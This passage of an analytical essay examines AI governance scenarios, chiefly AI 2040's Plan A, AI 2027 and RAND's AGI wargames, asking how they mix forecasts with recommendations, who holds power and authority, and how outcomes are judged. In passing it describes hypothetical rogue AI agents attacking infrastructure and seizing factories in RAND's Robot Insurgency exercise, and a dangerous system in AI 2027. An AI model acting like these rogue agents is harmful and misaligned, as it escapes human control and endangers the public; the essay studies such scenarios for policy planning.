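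A plan can be good advice even if nobody is likely to follow it. Timewell's *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for executives, covers the authors' own odds for Plan A and its alternatives. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers the plan unlikely to happen but worth pushing for.

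The advice depends more on the chance that the deal lasts than on the chance that anyone signs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting deal would be 100 units better than no deal and a broken one 50 units worse. If the deal has a 50% chance of lasting, signing it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 units on average. If the chance is 25%, signing is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 50 = −12.5 units, and the governments should refuse. This calculation doesn't include the probability of adoption, which matters to a campaigner deciding whether to spend years promoting Plan A but not to a government deciding whether to sign.

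The team worries that the deal might not last, so it plans to get what it needs from the deal within a decade or two. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons survived for decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The same worry explains why the team does not recommend its "Plan S", which would shut down frontier AI development altogether. According to Mowshowitz, the team sympathises with Plan S but thinks that such an agreement would be unstable and hard to sell.

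They also want critics to compare Plan A with real alternatives. Algorism, a website that broadly supports the plan, reports that the plan's postscript contrasts such alternatives with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices. It is reasonable to ask this of people who criticise a recommendation, but it would be a poor defence of a forecast, because a forecast can be wrong even if nobody has a better one.

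### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve Plan A before publication, criticized its framing as "selective optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo objected that Plan A is an optimistic forecast in which it is hard to tell which parts its authors want people to aim for and which they included for realism. Many other readers had the same difficulty.

For example, Alexander says that superintelligence arrives so soon after the 2040 handover only "for narrative flow", although the year in the title makes delaying superintelligence until 2040 look like the central recommendation. He thinks that if the AI systems of 2040 say they need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence is safe, people should give them until 2100. Ngo would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too.

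Ngo suggested removing all the dates so that readers would pay attention to the details. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have ridiculed it for leaving them out. That is a good reason to include dates, but their status should still be clear. The authors could have kept "2040" and said next to it that they chose the year for the story.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project referred readers to a supplement that shows which parts of Plan A are realistic and which are aspirational. But Mowshowitz expects that most people who react to Plan A won't read even the main text, and will reduce it to a few sentences such as "We should slow down AI development." They could easily picture a stagnant economy, although the economy in the story roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary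 of an interview with Kokotajlo.

Some parts are hard to classify as forecast or recommendation. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one admirer of the plan wrote that its authors seem to assume American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028. The commenter doubted this, and also asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, since it would have strong political reasons to. The authors may have predicted that the government would hold back, or they may have preferred private companies. A reader can't tell which from the plot, because the events would look the same either way.

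Mowshowitz defends Plan A by arguing that anyone who tells a story has to choose one path out of many and balance realism against hope. He considers the alternative, never telling such stories, far worse. He answers the complaint that too many unlikely things go right in Plan A by saying that some unlikely things always happen, and that a scenario without any would be even less likely.

This reply answers people who reject Plan A merely for being improbable, but it does not fully answer Ngo. If someone tosses a coin ten times, every exact sequence has the same probability, 1 in 1,024. Ten heads is still much less likely than five, because 252 sequences have five heads and only one has ten. Similarly, every detailed future is improbable, but readers can still ask whether all the surprises help the plan. Most of the good fortune in Plan A consists of American decisions. An American president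 can treat these as advice, but readers in Brazil or Belgium have to count them as luck because they have no say in them.

### Does detail create false coherence?

Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the UK government, objects to AI scenarios as a genre. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by members of the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism. Krier says that scenarios fix certain assumptions, so readers have to argue within the author's framework, and that it isn't very hard to design one that quietly favours a particular outcome. He also says that scenarios blur descriptive, predictive and normative statements "into one big story", and that their level of detail can create a false sense of coherence.

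The exchange contains an example of this blurring. Plan A says that no central planner has authority to regulate AI worldwide. Krier took this as a complaint and concluded that Plan A favored something like central planning. The reply to Krier says that the statement only described a constraint any plan has to work within, and that this constraint is not a fundamental problem. Krier had read a description as a value judgment. The reply calls this quoting out of context, which may be right, but other readers are likely to make the same mistake when a text mixes descriptions with value judgments.

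They largely concede this point. They "wish we could have done better" and say they wrote a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to clarify the matter, but they consider the difficulty inherent in the format.

The Plan A team does not accept that it is easy to write a scenario for any conclusion one likes. While working on the plan, they often wrote up ideas that seemed good, then found that these contradicted another part of it and had to choose between the two. Writing out the details does expose contradictions that a list of principles can hide, and the team recommends that the leading AI companies try it with their own plans.

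But a story can be coherent without being likely, and rival stories can be equally coherent. In *AI 2027*, for example, almost everyone dies in one ending and humanity settles the solar system in the other, yet the only difference at the branching point is which side wins a 6–4 vote. A coherent story with 20 independent details, each 95% likely, has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being right throughout. Krier is therefore right that readers should not take coherence as evidence of probability, though *AI 2027* is also right that coherence is hard to achieve.

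The authors also reply that the alternatives are worse, because most AI policy papers let their writers avoid making any real claims about the future. Plan A is specific enough to draw objections that nobody could raise to a paper that merely called for international cooperation. Krier called its proposed "heavy tax on AI persuasion" absurd, and the authors admitted that they did not love the idea either and asked for help in improving it. Another reader, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada in 2030.

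Plan A is open to criticism, but it is harder to test than *AI 2027*, which readers can check against events month by month. Most of Plan A describes what would happen after a deal, so if the US and China never sign one, nobody will find out whether China would have kept to it or whether the pause would have worked. The authors could always say that their plan would have succeeded. Their argument for detailed scenarios therefore supports their forecast better than their recommendation.

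### Labelling a passage

Readers can separate the different kinds of statement by labelling a passage one sentence at a time. The left-hand column of this table paraphrases Alexander's account of part of Plan A. All its sentences are in the present tense and sound equally certain.

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the late 2020s, AI improves so fast that the US government can't control the situation. | Predicted | The authors expect this if the race continues. |
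| 2. A wise president proposes joint regulation to China. | Stipulated | Alexander attributes America's wisdom to "narrative fiat". The authors also recommend the proposal. |
| 3. China agrees, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. | Predicted, if 2 happens | The authors want other countries to behave believably. |
| 4. The two governments track down 98.5% of existing chips. | Predicted, if 3 happens | This is the authors' estimate, and they explain their methods. |
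| 5. They pause at AI systems as capable as the greatest human geniuses. | Hoped for | This is the policy that the authors recommend. |
| 6. Trustworthy AI advisers help voters and politicians to make better decisions. | Hoped for | Alexander calls this a dream and a hope. |
| 7. In 2040, humans put aligned AI in charge of nuclear weapons. | Hoped for | The authors recommend this once people are very certain that AI is aligned. The date is speculative. |
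| 8. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. | Stipulated | The timing serves the narrative. |

The labels show what kind of objection each sentence is open to. Saying that no president would do what sentence 2 describes doesn't contradict the authors, but it is a good reason to look for a plan that requires less wisdom. Doubts about sentence 3 are more serious because the recommendation depends on China's agreement, which Alexander calls "plausible", a weaker claim than "likely". Someone can accept all the authors' facts and still object to sentence 7 because they believe humans should never give up control of nuclear weapons.

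Sentence 6 is the hardest to label because it expresses a hope that the plot also depends on. Alexander says the AI advisers are the authors' explanation for why politicians find the will to solve their problems in the 2030s. If the advisers turn out to be unreliable, or if voters ignore them, much of the later story has no explanation. An author may hope for something without evidence, but when the rest of a plan depends on that hope, readers should ask for the same evidence as they would for a prediction.

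## Who gets to decide

In the passage above, "humans" put AI in charge of nuclear weapons in 2040. That could mean that two presidents did it against the wishes of nearly everyone else, or that people in every country voted for it first. Both fit the plot, but many readers would accept one and reject the other.

The two cases differ in who has power, authority and standing. Power is the ability to bring something about or prevent it. Authority is the right to make the decision, which gives other people a reason to go along with it even if they would have chosen differently. Standing means having interests that count in judging outcomes. In *AI 2027*, China gains power but no authority over the model it steals from OpenBrain. A regulator with a good statute and no inspectors has authority but very little power. Small children have standing in decisions about AI without power or authority,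 and so perhaps do animals, whose welfare is the subject of one AI wargame.

Who has power is a factual question. Authority is partly factual, because anyone can look up what the law allows, but whether the law gives the decision to the right people is a question of value. Who has standing is also a question of value. A forecaster can therefore predict that a few people will hold all the power without making a value judgment, but does make one if they treat those people's agreement as settling the matter or ignore what everybody else loses.

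Authors also make choices outside the plot about who decides. They choose who takes part in an exercise, and before that somebody has to choose who writes the script. A group can have a say in the story but none in writing it. For example, an author can give farmers a vote in the plot without ever having talked to a farmer.

### Ten votes in *AI 2027*

The Agent-4 committee's vote was 6–4. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and a second switch would have led to the scenario's other ending. The public and other countries have no vote.

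The AI Futures Project presented this as a forecast, and it is a reasonable one, because a few people in one company and the White House may well be the only ones able to stop such a system in time. The group does not seem to approve of so few people having that power. On its website for Plan A, it writes that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Extinction happens in the race ending, so the concentration of power presumably refers to the slowdown ending, which the group originally added to show a more hopeful outcome.

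The group's advice that slowing down is better than racing would still follow if Congress had voted instead of the committee, because it rests on the danger from Agent-4. But someone who thinks no ten people have the right to make this decision, however wisely they vote, could accept every event in the slowdown ending and still deny that the ending is "hopeful."

### A majority weighted by bargaining clout

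Plan A is a recommendation, so the fact that its decision-makers would probably have the power isn't enough to justify choosing them. Under the plan, the US and China can each see how the other uses its AI chips. Each can also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own by doing so. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

To show how countries would settle disputes, the AI Futures Project gives an example set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system keep learning while people use it. All AI research is public by then, so the rest of the world soon notices. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine. American regulators want to ban it, because they check a model's safety before release and their checks wouldn't cover anything the model learned afterwards. The American president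 calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten" and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. The AI Futures Project expects a pattern to emerge in which every country bans a practice once "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

The word "majority" comes from voting and suggests that the losing side has a duty to accept the result. But the authors introduce the pattern as an "equilibrium", the point where bargaining settles down, which is a claim about power. They may be right that strong countries will get their way, but this gives weaker ones no reason to think the outcome is fair.

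The rule also leaves the role of weaker countries unclear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US has 45% of the world's bargaining power, China has 40% and all other countries share 15%. If the US and China agree, nobody can outvote them. If they disagree, the other countries decide the outcome, because the US needs a little over 5 points from them to win and China needs a little over 10. Yet in the authors' example these countries have no influence, since two presidents settle everything by telephone. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had one vote instead, the US and China would have two votes and would need to persuade 95 other governments. The same opinions about the same technique could produce a ban under one weighting and not under the other, so the choice of weights is a value judgment about authority, even if the authors see it as realism.

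The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A lacks a decision procedure. It describes in detail how governments would monitor chips and how they could destroy them, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to permit. 1a3orn thinks an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight about. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results from a plain contest of strength. A government that has just put its economy at a rival's mercy will want to know how a disagreement would be handled before anyone destroys chips, and arguing alone would not reassure it.

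1a3orn also thinks the gap has a reason. Any procedure that suited the US would tend not to suit China, and neither would happily let other countries break a tie. The threat of destruction may also work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who usually disagree. A government could also use the threat for other purposes, such as hurting a rival that depends more heavily on AI chips.

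One of Plan A's authors replied under the post that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked, but argued that Plan A would be a significant improvement on the status quo even with so little structure.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the missing procedure makes Plan A worse than no deal, but a weaker reply to 1a3orn's main worry, that governments won't sign a deal that lacks such a procedure. The trade example does not settle the matter, though, because in 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases after the US blocked the appointment of new members. A written procedure can give small countries authority for as long as the large ones tolerate it. That is still more than Plan A offers them, though less than 1a3orn's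 comparison suggests.

### Does the plan strengthen the state?

Krier objects to the power Plan A would give governments over their own citizens. In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, Krier accepts that concentrated commercial power is bad but thinks states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have. Plan A would let governments tap data centres' networks and shut down most of the computing power used for training. Krier says the plan's checks are designed to catch countries that break the deal, and would do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers at home.

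The authors reply that Plan A spreads power more widely than the present course does. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, more countries would have a say in how AI is governed, and the public would be able to inspect the research. They also think Krier underestimates the existing powers of an American president, who can look inside data centres, take control of a company under emergency production laws or stop it from selling a model abroad. In their view, the network taps mostly let foreign governments and the public see what the US government can see anyway.

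Both sides may be right, because Plan A mostly counts who holds power at the top, while Krier is asking how much power is left to ordinary citizens. Suppose three companies in one country lead the field today, and Plan A spreads that power across thirty companies in ten countries. If each of the ten governments can also read what its citizens ask their AI systems, every citizen has less power relative to the state than before.

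Some of the plan's details support Krier's side. 1a3orn reports the plan's worldwide limits on AI services that keep no record of what users ask, measured in equivalents of the H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Up to 100,000 of these could run consumer services with full privacy protection, up to 100 million could run services with weaker, probabilistic protection, and up to 100 billion could run services with none. If the world used its whole allowance, about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The author who replied to 1a3orn said that Plan A would still work tolerably well with a much larger share of private services. The plan could therefore survive without the limits, which makes it harder to see why they should be so tight.

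The argument that governments already have these powers also leaves out the difference between power and authority. A commenter under 1a3orn's post points out that the US government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. To get other conversations, it would have to lie to the company about its reasons. With direct access to the hardware, it wouldn't have to ask. The government's legal authority might be unchanged, but no company would be in a position to refuse. In the discussion under the reply to Krier, one of the authors conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than the status quo, and called this a genuine downside for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

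Another commenter argued more generally that for any plan that manages the risks of AI without concentrating power, there is a very similar plan that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries out the plan, and that those people will prefer the second one. Plan A without its privacy rules is an example of the second kind. The reply was that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than one global dictator. That seems right, but Plan A's claim to spread power then depends heavily on the other democracies in the group having real influence, which Plan A doesn't establish.

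### The rest of the world

Other countries gain a good deal from Plan A. They can read all the research, their companies can compete near the frontier, and some host data centres. A commenter who likes the plan imagines European governments auditing one another's AI systems, because none would want its neighbours to read its secrets.

It is much less clear whether they gain any authority. 1a3orn doubts that democracies other than the US would have real influence, since China would object to being outvoted, and can't tell whether such influence is meant as a prediction or only a hope. Hosting data centres wouldn't necessarily give a country authority either. Krier mentions Canada and Mongolia as hosts, whose role is to help the two superpowers threaten each other's chips. A host might gain some bargaining power because the chips need its electricity and police, but it would also have put a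 military target on its own soil under a deal whose main terms two other countries had agreed.

*AI 2027* gives other countries even less to do, and its slowdown ending finishes with a world government under American control. In a forecast, a small role for these countries may reflect only a low opinion of their power, but a recommendation needs a further argument for it. Someone could argue that only the US and China can move fast enough, and that everyone would be safer as a result. This would give people elsewhere standing, because their safety is part of the case for the deal, but no authority over its terms. Readers in those countries might accept this arrangement if their governments could at least refuse to take part, but the rule that a practice gets banned "everywhere" suggests that they couldn't.

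### RAND's committee rooms

An exercise needs people to play the decision-makers, whom a written scenario only has to describe. RAND's AGI exercises use its "Day After" format. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that researchers had used this format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. That history may help explain why the AI exercises began with national security officials. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*.

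*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these exercises in detail. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each player represented the interests of an office but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The players discussed options that RAND had written and presented as coming from their fictional staffs, and agreed on advice for the president.

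The exercise begins just after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Players said the right response depended on the culprit. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but they would need China's help quickly if rogue AI were responsible. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, plans for shutting down vulnerable machines, backups for essential services and a private channel to Beijing.

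In two of the four runs, players also discussed the public. They worried about panic, wanted to track the national mood and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines or leave them alone. The committee is trying to protect the public, so the public's interests count in this exercise. But the public appears mainly as people for officials to calm and direct, and the report doesn't mention anyone suggesting that officials consult them.

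The list of roles gives a misleading idea of who played them. The report's figures add up to 50 players, of whom seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere (15 of them junior). In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials. To find officials, RAND started with offices that work on AI and national security, then followed recommendations from invitees and its own experts. The current officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, so none came from the departments responsible for labour or health.

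RAND has since tried other groups of players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 players, about 12 in each. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes mock cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed these exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, which used two scripts called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society".

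| Exercise | Players | Crisis | Main requests or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs (Smith and colleagues) | 50 American officials, former officials and analysts | Rogue AI agents attack infrastructure | Fast analysis of AI systems, stronger infrastructure and a response plan |
| Viral Uplift, ten runs (Shenk and colleagues) | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
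| European cabinets, three runs (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each country | Criminals exploit an AI model that the government has backed | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing and more information from developers |
| Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, 26 runs (Sytsma) | People from government, business and civil society | Advanced AI disrupts the economy | Job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets |

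### Did the cast change the advice?

This table is consistent with the idea that people recommend whatever suits their own position, but it doesn't prove it. Security officials asked for better intelligence and stronger defences, while games that included business and civil society produced warnings about jobs. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, extends this pattern. It recommends that insurers and investors reward careful AI developers and that employers and unions plan for lost jobs. The main requests of the Robot Insurgency players included none of these ideas.

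But the groups also faced different crises. Any group that has just watched a virus escape will ask for better virus surveillance, and almost anyone given a script about economic disruption will talk about jobs. The European officials, unlike the Americans, had a government that had paid for the dangerous model and would have to admit a mistake before acting against its developer. Their request for independent testing may reflect that position more than their being European.

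The way RAND collects its results makes comparison harder still. Its notetakers record what players ask for and their own view of what the discussion implies, and its analysts then decide which issues mattered most. Players are all asked which capabilities and plans a government needs, so they will probably list capabilities and plans. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs. These are sensible ways to explore a new subject, which is the purpose of the exercises, but they don't isolate the effect of having different players.

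Robot Insurgency comes closest to a fair comparison, because a group almost entirely of analysts and a group entirely of officials played nearly the same script. But Smith and colleagues mostly report the four runs together. For example, they mention that players discussed the public in two runs without saying which two. Even if they had separated the results, one run with each kind of group would prove very little.

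To test whether the scenario or the choice of players better explains the advice, national security officials and a group of union, business and community representatives could each play both the cyberattack and the economic crisis, with the same facilitator and the same list of options. Five runs of each combination would take 20 sessions and about 240 people, which is feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds of sessions. If the officials worried about safety nets in the economic crisis as much as the union representatives did, the scenario would be the better explanation. If the two groups gave different advice in both crises, the choice of players would be.

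There is some evidence that players' values matter even when the script stays the same. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which China and an American company both appear close to AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. A designer who invited more people of either kind would presumably shift the balance of advice. However, these players may also have disagreed about the facts, such as whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

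### Who writes the script

A scenario's writers have more influence than its players, because they decide what the players respond to. The AI Futures Project lists six authors for Plan A, who drew on conversations with experts at leading American AI companies, experience inside OpenAI, discussions with policymakers, and tabletop exercises. Krier sees Plan A as evidence of a "monoculture problem" in AI safety. The authors replied that some of their proposals are highly original, and asked where else anyone had seriously suggested making all AI research public.

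The answer doesn't fully address the complaint, because six people with similar backgrounds can have an original idea and still all overlook the same objection. But a narrow group of authors hasn't necessarily overlooked anything, and critics have positions of their own. Krier works for an AI company and jokes about how this will look to readers.

Scenarios written for governments tend to draw on more people, as GO-Science's did, though often of similar kinds. In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a one-day exercise that the think tank held with the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business. The Clingendael Institute's *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025) was written for the Dutch intelligence service and the country's digital infrastructure authority, and it assesses its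 futures for their effects on national security. That is a reasonable focus for an intelligence service, but anyone who later uses the scenarios in a debate about schools or hospitals will be relying on futures chosen for another purpose.

Wider participation is possible. Barnett and colleagues found computing projects that involved marginalised groups, and more than 150 people from 38 countries used an online platform to help develop climate scenarios for ClimateWorks (2020). Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that about a third of the participants in a workshop on AI and work came from industry, and most of the others came from unions or civil society. The workshop's organisers observe that people who build AI rarely take part in the same discussions as those who represent the workers it affects.

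It is worth checking what such participants are allowed to change. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop responded to two futures the organisers had prepared, so they probably had much less influence over the futures than over the recommendations. The climate participants helped with the scenarios from the start. A union representative who joins at the last stage can say how a government should respond to mass unemployment, but it may be too late to suggest a future in which workers have a say in how employers introduce AI.

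### The case for a narrow cast

The best argument for filling a wargame with national security officials is that they would be the ones making decisions in a real crisis. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and a committee with a few hours to respond to an attack will not consult the public. Rehearsing with the same kind of people should show what they would misunderstand and which plans they lack, and it doesn't require including everyone the crisis would affect. These officials also have a claim to authority, at least within the United States, because voters elect the president, who chooses the members of the cabinet, and the Senate confirms most of them.

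The argument depends on a forecast about who would decide, and AI scenarios differ on this. *AI 2027* puts company leaders on the committee alongside officials, while RAND's Principals Committee has only officials. The Robot Insurgency players found that they couldn't do much without help from the companies that make and run the affected machines, from AI developers and, if the attacker was a rogue AI, from China. Cibralic and colleagues similarly start from the view that governments are unlikely to manage the risks in time because private firms do most of the important research. If a wargame is meant to reflect the distribution of power, it does so poorly when no one plays those firms or the Chinese government.

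The players also don't match the roles very closely, since only seven of the 50 had ever been principals. RAND could reply that analysts know how these offices work and that it never wanted a perfect copy. It kept the exercise short partly so that many different groups could play, and says a breadth of participants is especially valuable when the effects of AGI are so uncertain. That is a good reply, but RAND can't make it and also argue that the cast has to be narrow to be realistic.

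Even a perfect copy of the committee would show only what the committee would probably do. RAND also wants to learn what the US should prepare, and it treats the players' requests as possible areas for government investment. For that purpose, it matters whether the players have noticed everyone whose interests count. For example, the officials might recommend a way to switch off every robot in a city, and a nurse or a disabled person who relies on a robot could explain what would happen next.

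There is usually time to ask them. The committee has to respond to the attack within hours, but a government can spend months deciding whether to require an off switch in every robot. Some RAND exercises already end with a discussion of what people could have done before the crisis, and Smith and colleagues mention that concerns about civil rights came up in two runs that included this discussion. A designer could keep the officials for the crisis and bring in other people for the discussion. They would need enough time to speak. In a two-hour exercise with 16 players, each person has at most seven and a half minutes on average, and briefings reduce that further.

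## What counts as a good outcome

Suppose the nurse gets seven minutes to speak and convinces everyone that people who rely on robots have standing. The officials still have to decide how many of those people they would put at risk to stop an attack, and that depends on what they count as a good outcome.

Anyone who calls an outcome good makes five choices: whom it is good for, by which criteria, over what period, compared with what, and how to combine gains with losses. "AI was good for Britain" could mean that British output in 2030 is higher than it would have been without AI. A critic could accept the figure and still reject the claim because wages fell, the gains disappeared by 2040, or other countries did better. The critic might also think that no gain to shareholders makes up for a clerk losing their job.

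### Good for the United States

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) say openly whose interests they have in mind. They describe eight futures and sort them by how many actors develop AGI and whose power it increases.

| | Empowers the US | Empowers US adversaries | Disempowers both | AGI halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
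| Several actors | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

One paper calls a future led by a coalition of democracies a "positive outcome (from a U.S. perspective)". Many scenarios call an outcome positive without saying from whose perspective.

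The criterion is national power, compared with each country's position before AGI. In "Cold War 2", the US and China develop roughly equal AGI. The US keeps pace with China but loses its clear economic and military edge, so the scenario is listed among the futures that empower America's adversaries. It would be listed there even if Americans and Chinese were both far better off than today.

A country can lose relative power while its people prosper. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, China's economy is 1,024 times its original size (2¹⁰) and America's is about 9,500 times (2.5¹⁰). The American economy has grown about ninefold relative to China's, but China's people have probably had the best decade in history. Alexander uses the example to show that such a gap would be dangerous. That is a good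 reason to track relative power, but living standards need a separate measure.

Pavel and colleagues also consider the possibility that the US and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world. They cover it under the first two columns because one side usually gains more. A reader in Kenya might think it should have its own column.

The last column has a different problem. In "The Corked Bottle", countries sign a treaty after a serious AI accident, while "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is about war. Both halt AGI, and the report defines this end state as one in which AGI has no impact on geopolitics. The treaty and the war are equivalent if judged only by AGI's effect on national power, though surely no one at RAND considers them equally good.

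In the report's 26 interviews, experts generally disliked the idea that the US would simply "win" or "lose". They expected a large and very mixed transformation of society. The classification partly reflects this by including columns for futures in which neither side gains, but it still sorts scenarios by power alone, even those that mention citizens' well-being.

This is a reasonable choice for a geopolitics report that is written for American policymakers and makes no policy recommendations. But the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also covers effects on the social contract and human agency, so a future could count as bad there because people had lost control of their own lives, regardless of which country was ahead.

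### Growth, wages and the year 2030

Economists often use a country's output to measure its total gains. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy up to 2030 under "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The scenarios' names describe how much changes, so readers decide for themselves whether they like it.

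By 2030, output is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income also falls from 60% to 45%. Suppose the economy would have produced 100 units without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. With AI it produces 132. Workers get 45% of that, or 59.4 units, and owners get 72.6. Workers as a group end up with about what they would have had anyway, and the owners receive the whole gain. (Many workers own some capital through their pensions, so the division between people is less stark.)

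The total for workers also hides a shift between occupations. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. An electrician and an accountant could therefore disagree about whether they want this future, even if both accept all the model's numbers.

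Comparing the economy with one that has no AI is the right way to measure AI's effect, but people more often compare their pay with what they used to earn. Suppose pay would have risen by 8% by 2030 without AI. An accountant whose pay is 11.5% below that level earns 1.08 × 0.885 ≈ 0.96 of today's pay, a cut of about 4%. An accountant only 5% below it would earn about 3% more than today and might not notice the loss.

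The choice of period matters at least as much. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they don't model rapid progress in robotics. In their framework, new capital takes time to build, so much of the early gain goes to people who already own some. In the long run, all the gains in standard models go to workers, and wages typically rise. The paper therefore covers the years in which workers do worst. Someone looking at the same process in 2045 might judge it much more favorably, although a 58-year-old accountant who loses a job in 2029 may not be working by then. Capable robots could also change the long-run outcome.

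The paper lists what it leaves out, including catastrophic risks and the value people get from using AI at home. For example, a daughter who uses AI to manage her father's care gains nothing in the model. The model represents inequality only roughly, because everyone within each of its two groups of occupations earns the same wage.

The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults. When it fed their median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. But the questions were about what people expected AI to do and how quickly displaced workers would find jobs, so we can't infer from the match whether respondents would welcome this future.

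### A dividend and a share of the galaxies

Under Plan A, everyone receives a share of the gains in cash. In Alexander's account, this "citizen's dividend" begins at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments limit how fast anyone can deploy new computing power and robots, auction permits for this capacity, and use the proceeds for the dividend.

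There are other ways to share the gains, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals. A payment and a share of the capital could give people the same income, but a government can stop a payment more easily than it can take away property. Someone who values independence as well as income may therefore prefer that people own a share.

The plan also gives other countries part of the future proceeds for following the rules. Alexander says this isn't strictly necessary, since they couldn't do much with AI on their own, but calls it "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". That treats the share as a gift, though the remark is Alexander's own and the AI Futures Project hasn't endorsed it. If the interests of people in those countries count whether or not their governments could cause trouble, they may be owed a share. The plot would be the same whether the share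 was a gift or something they were owed.

Much later, the plan has to divide up space. The team moved this part to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. In the epilogue, people can trade their claims in space for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before AGI can buy up other people's galaxies. This creates a permanent underclass, though its members are rich by the standards of 2026.

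*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating permanent inequality as tolerable. The author would feel lucky to get the rest of Plan A, and ranks it among the best 5% of likely futures. But they expect resources to determine how long people can live, so someone with one galaxy would live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

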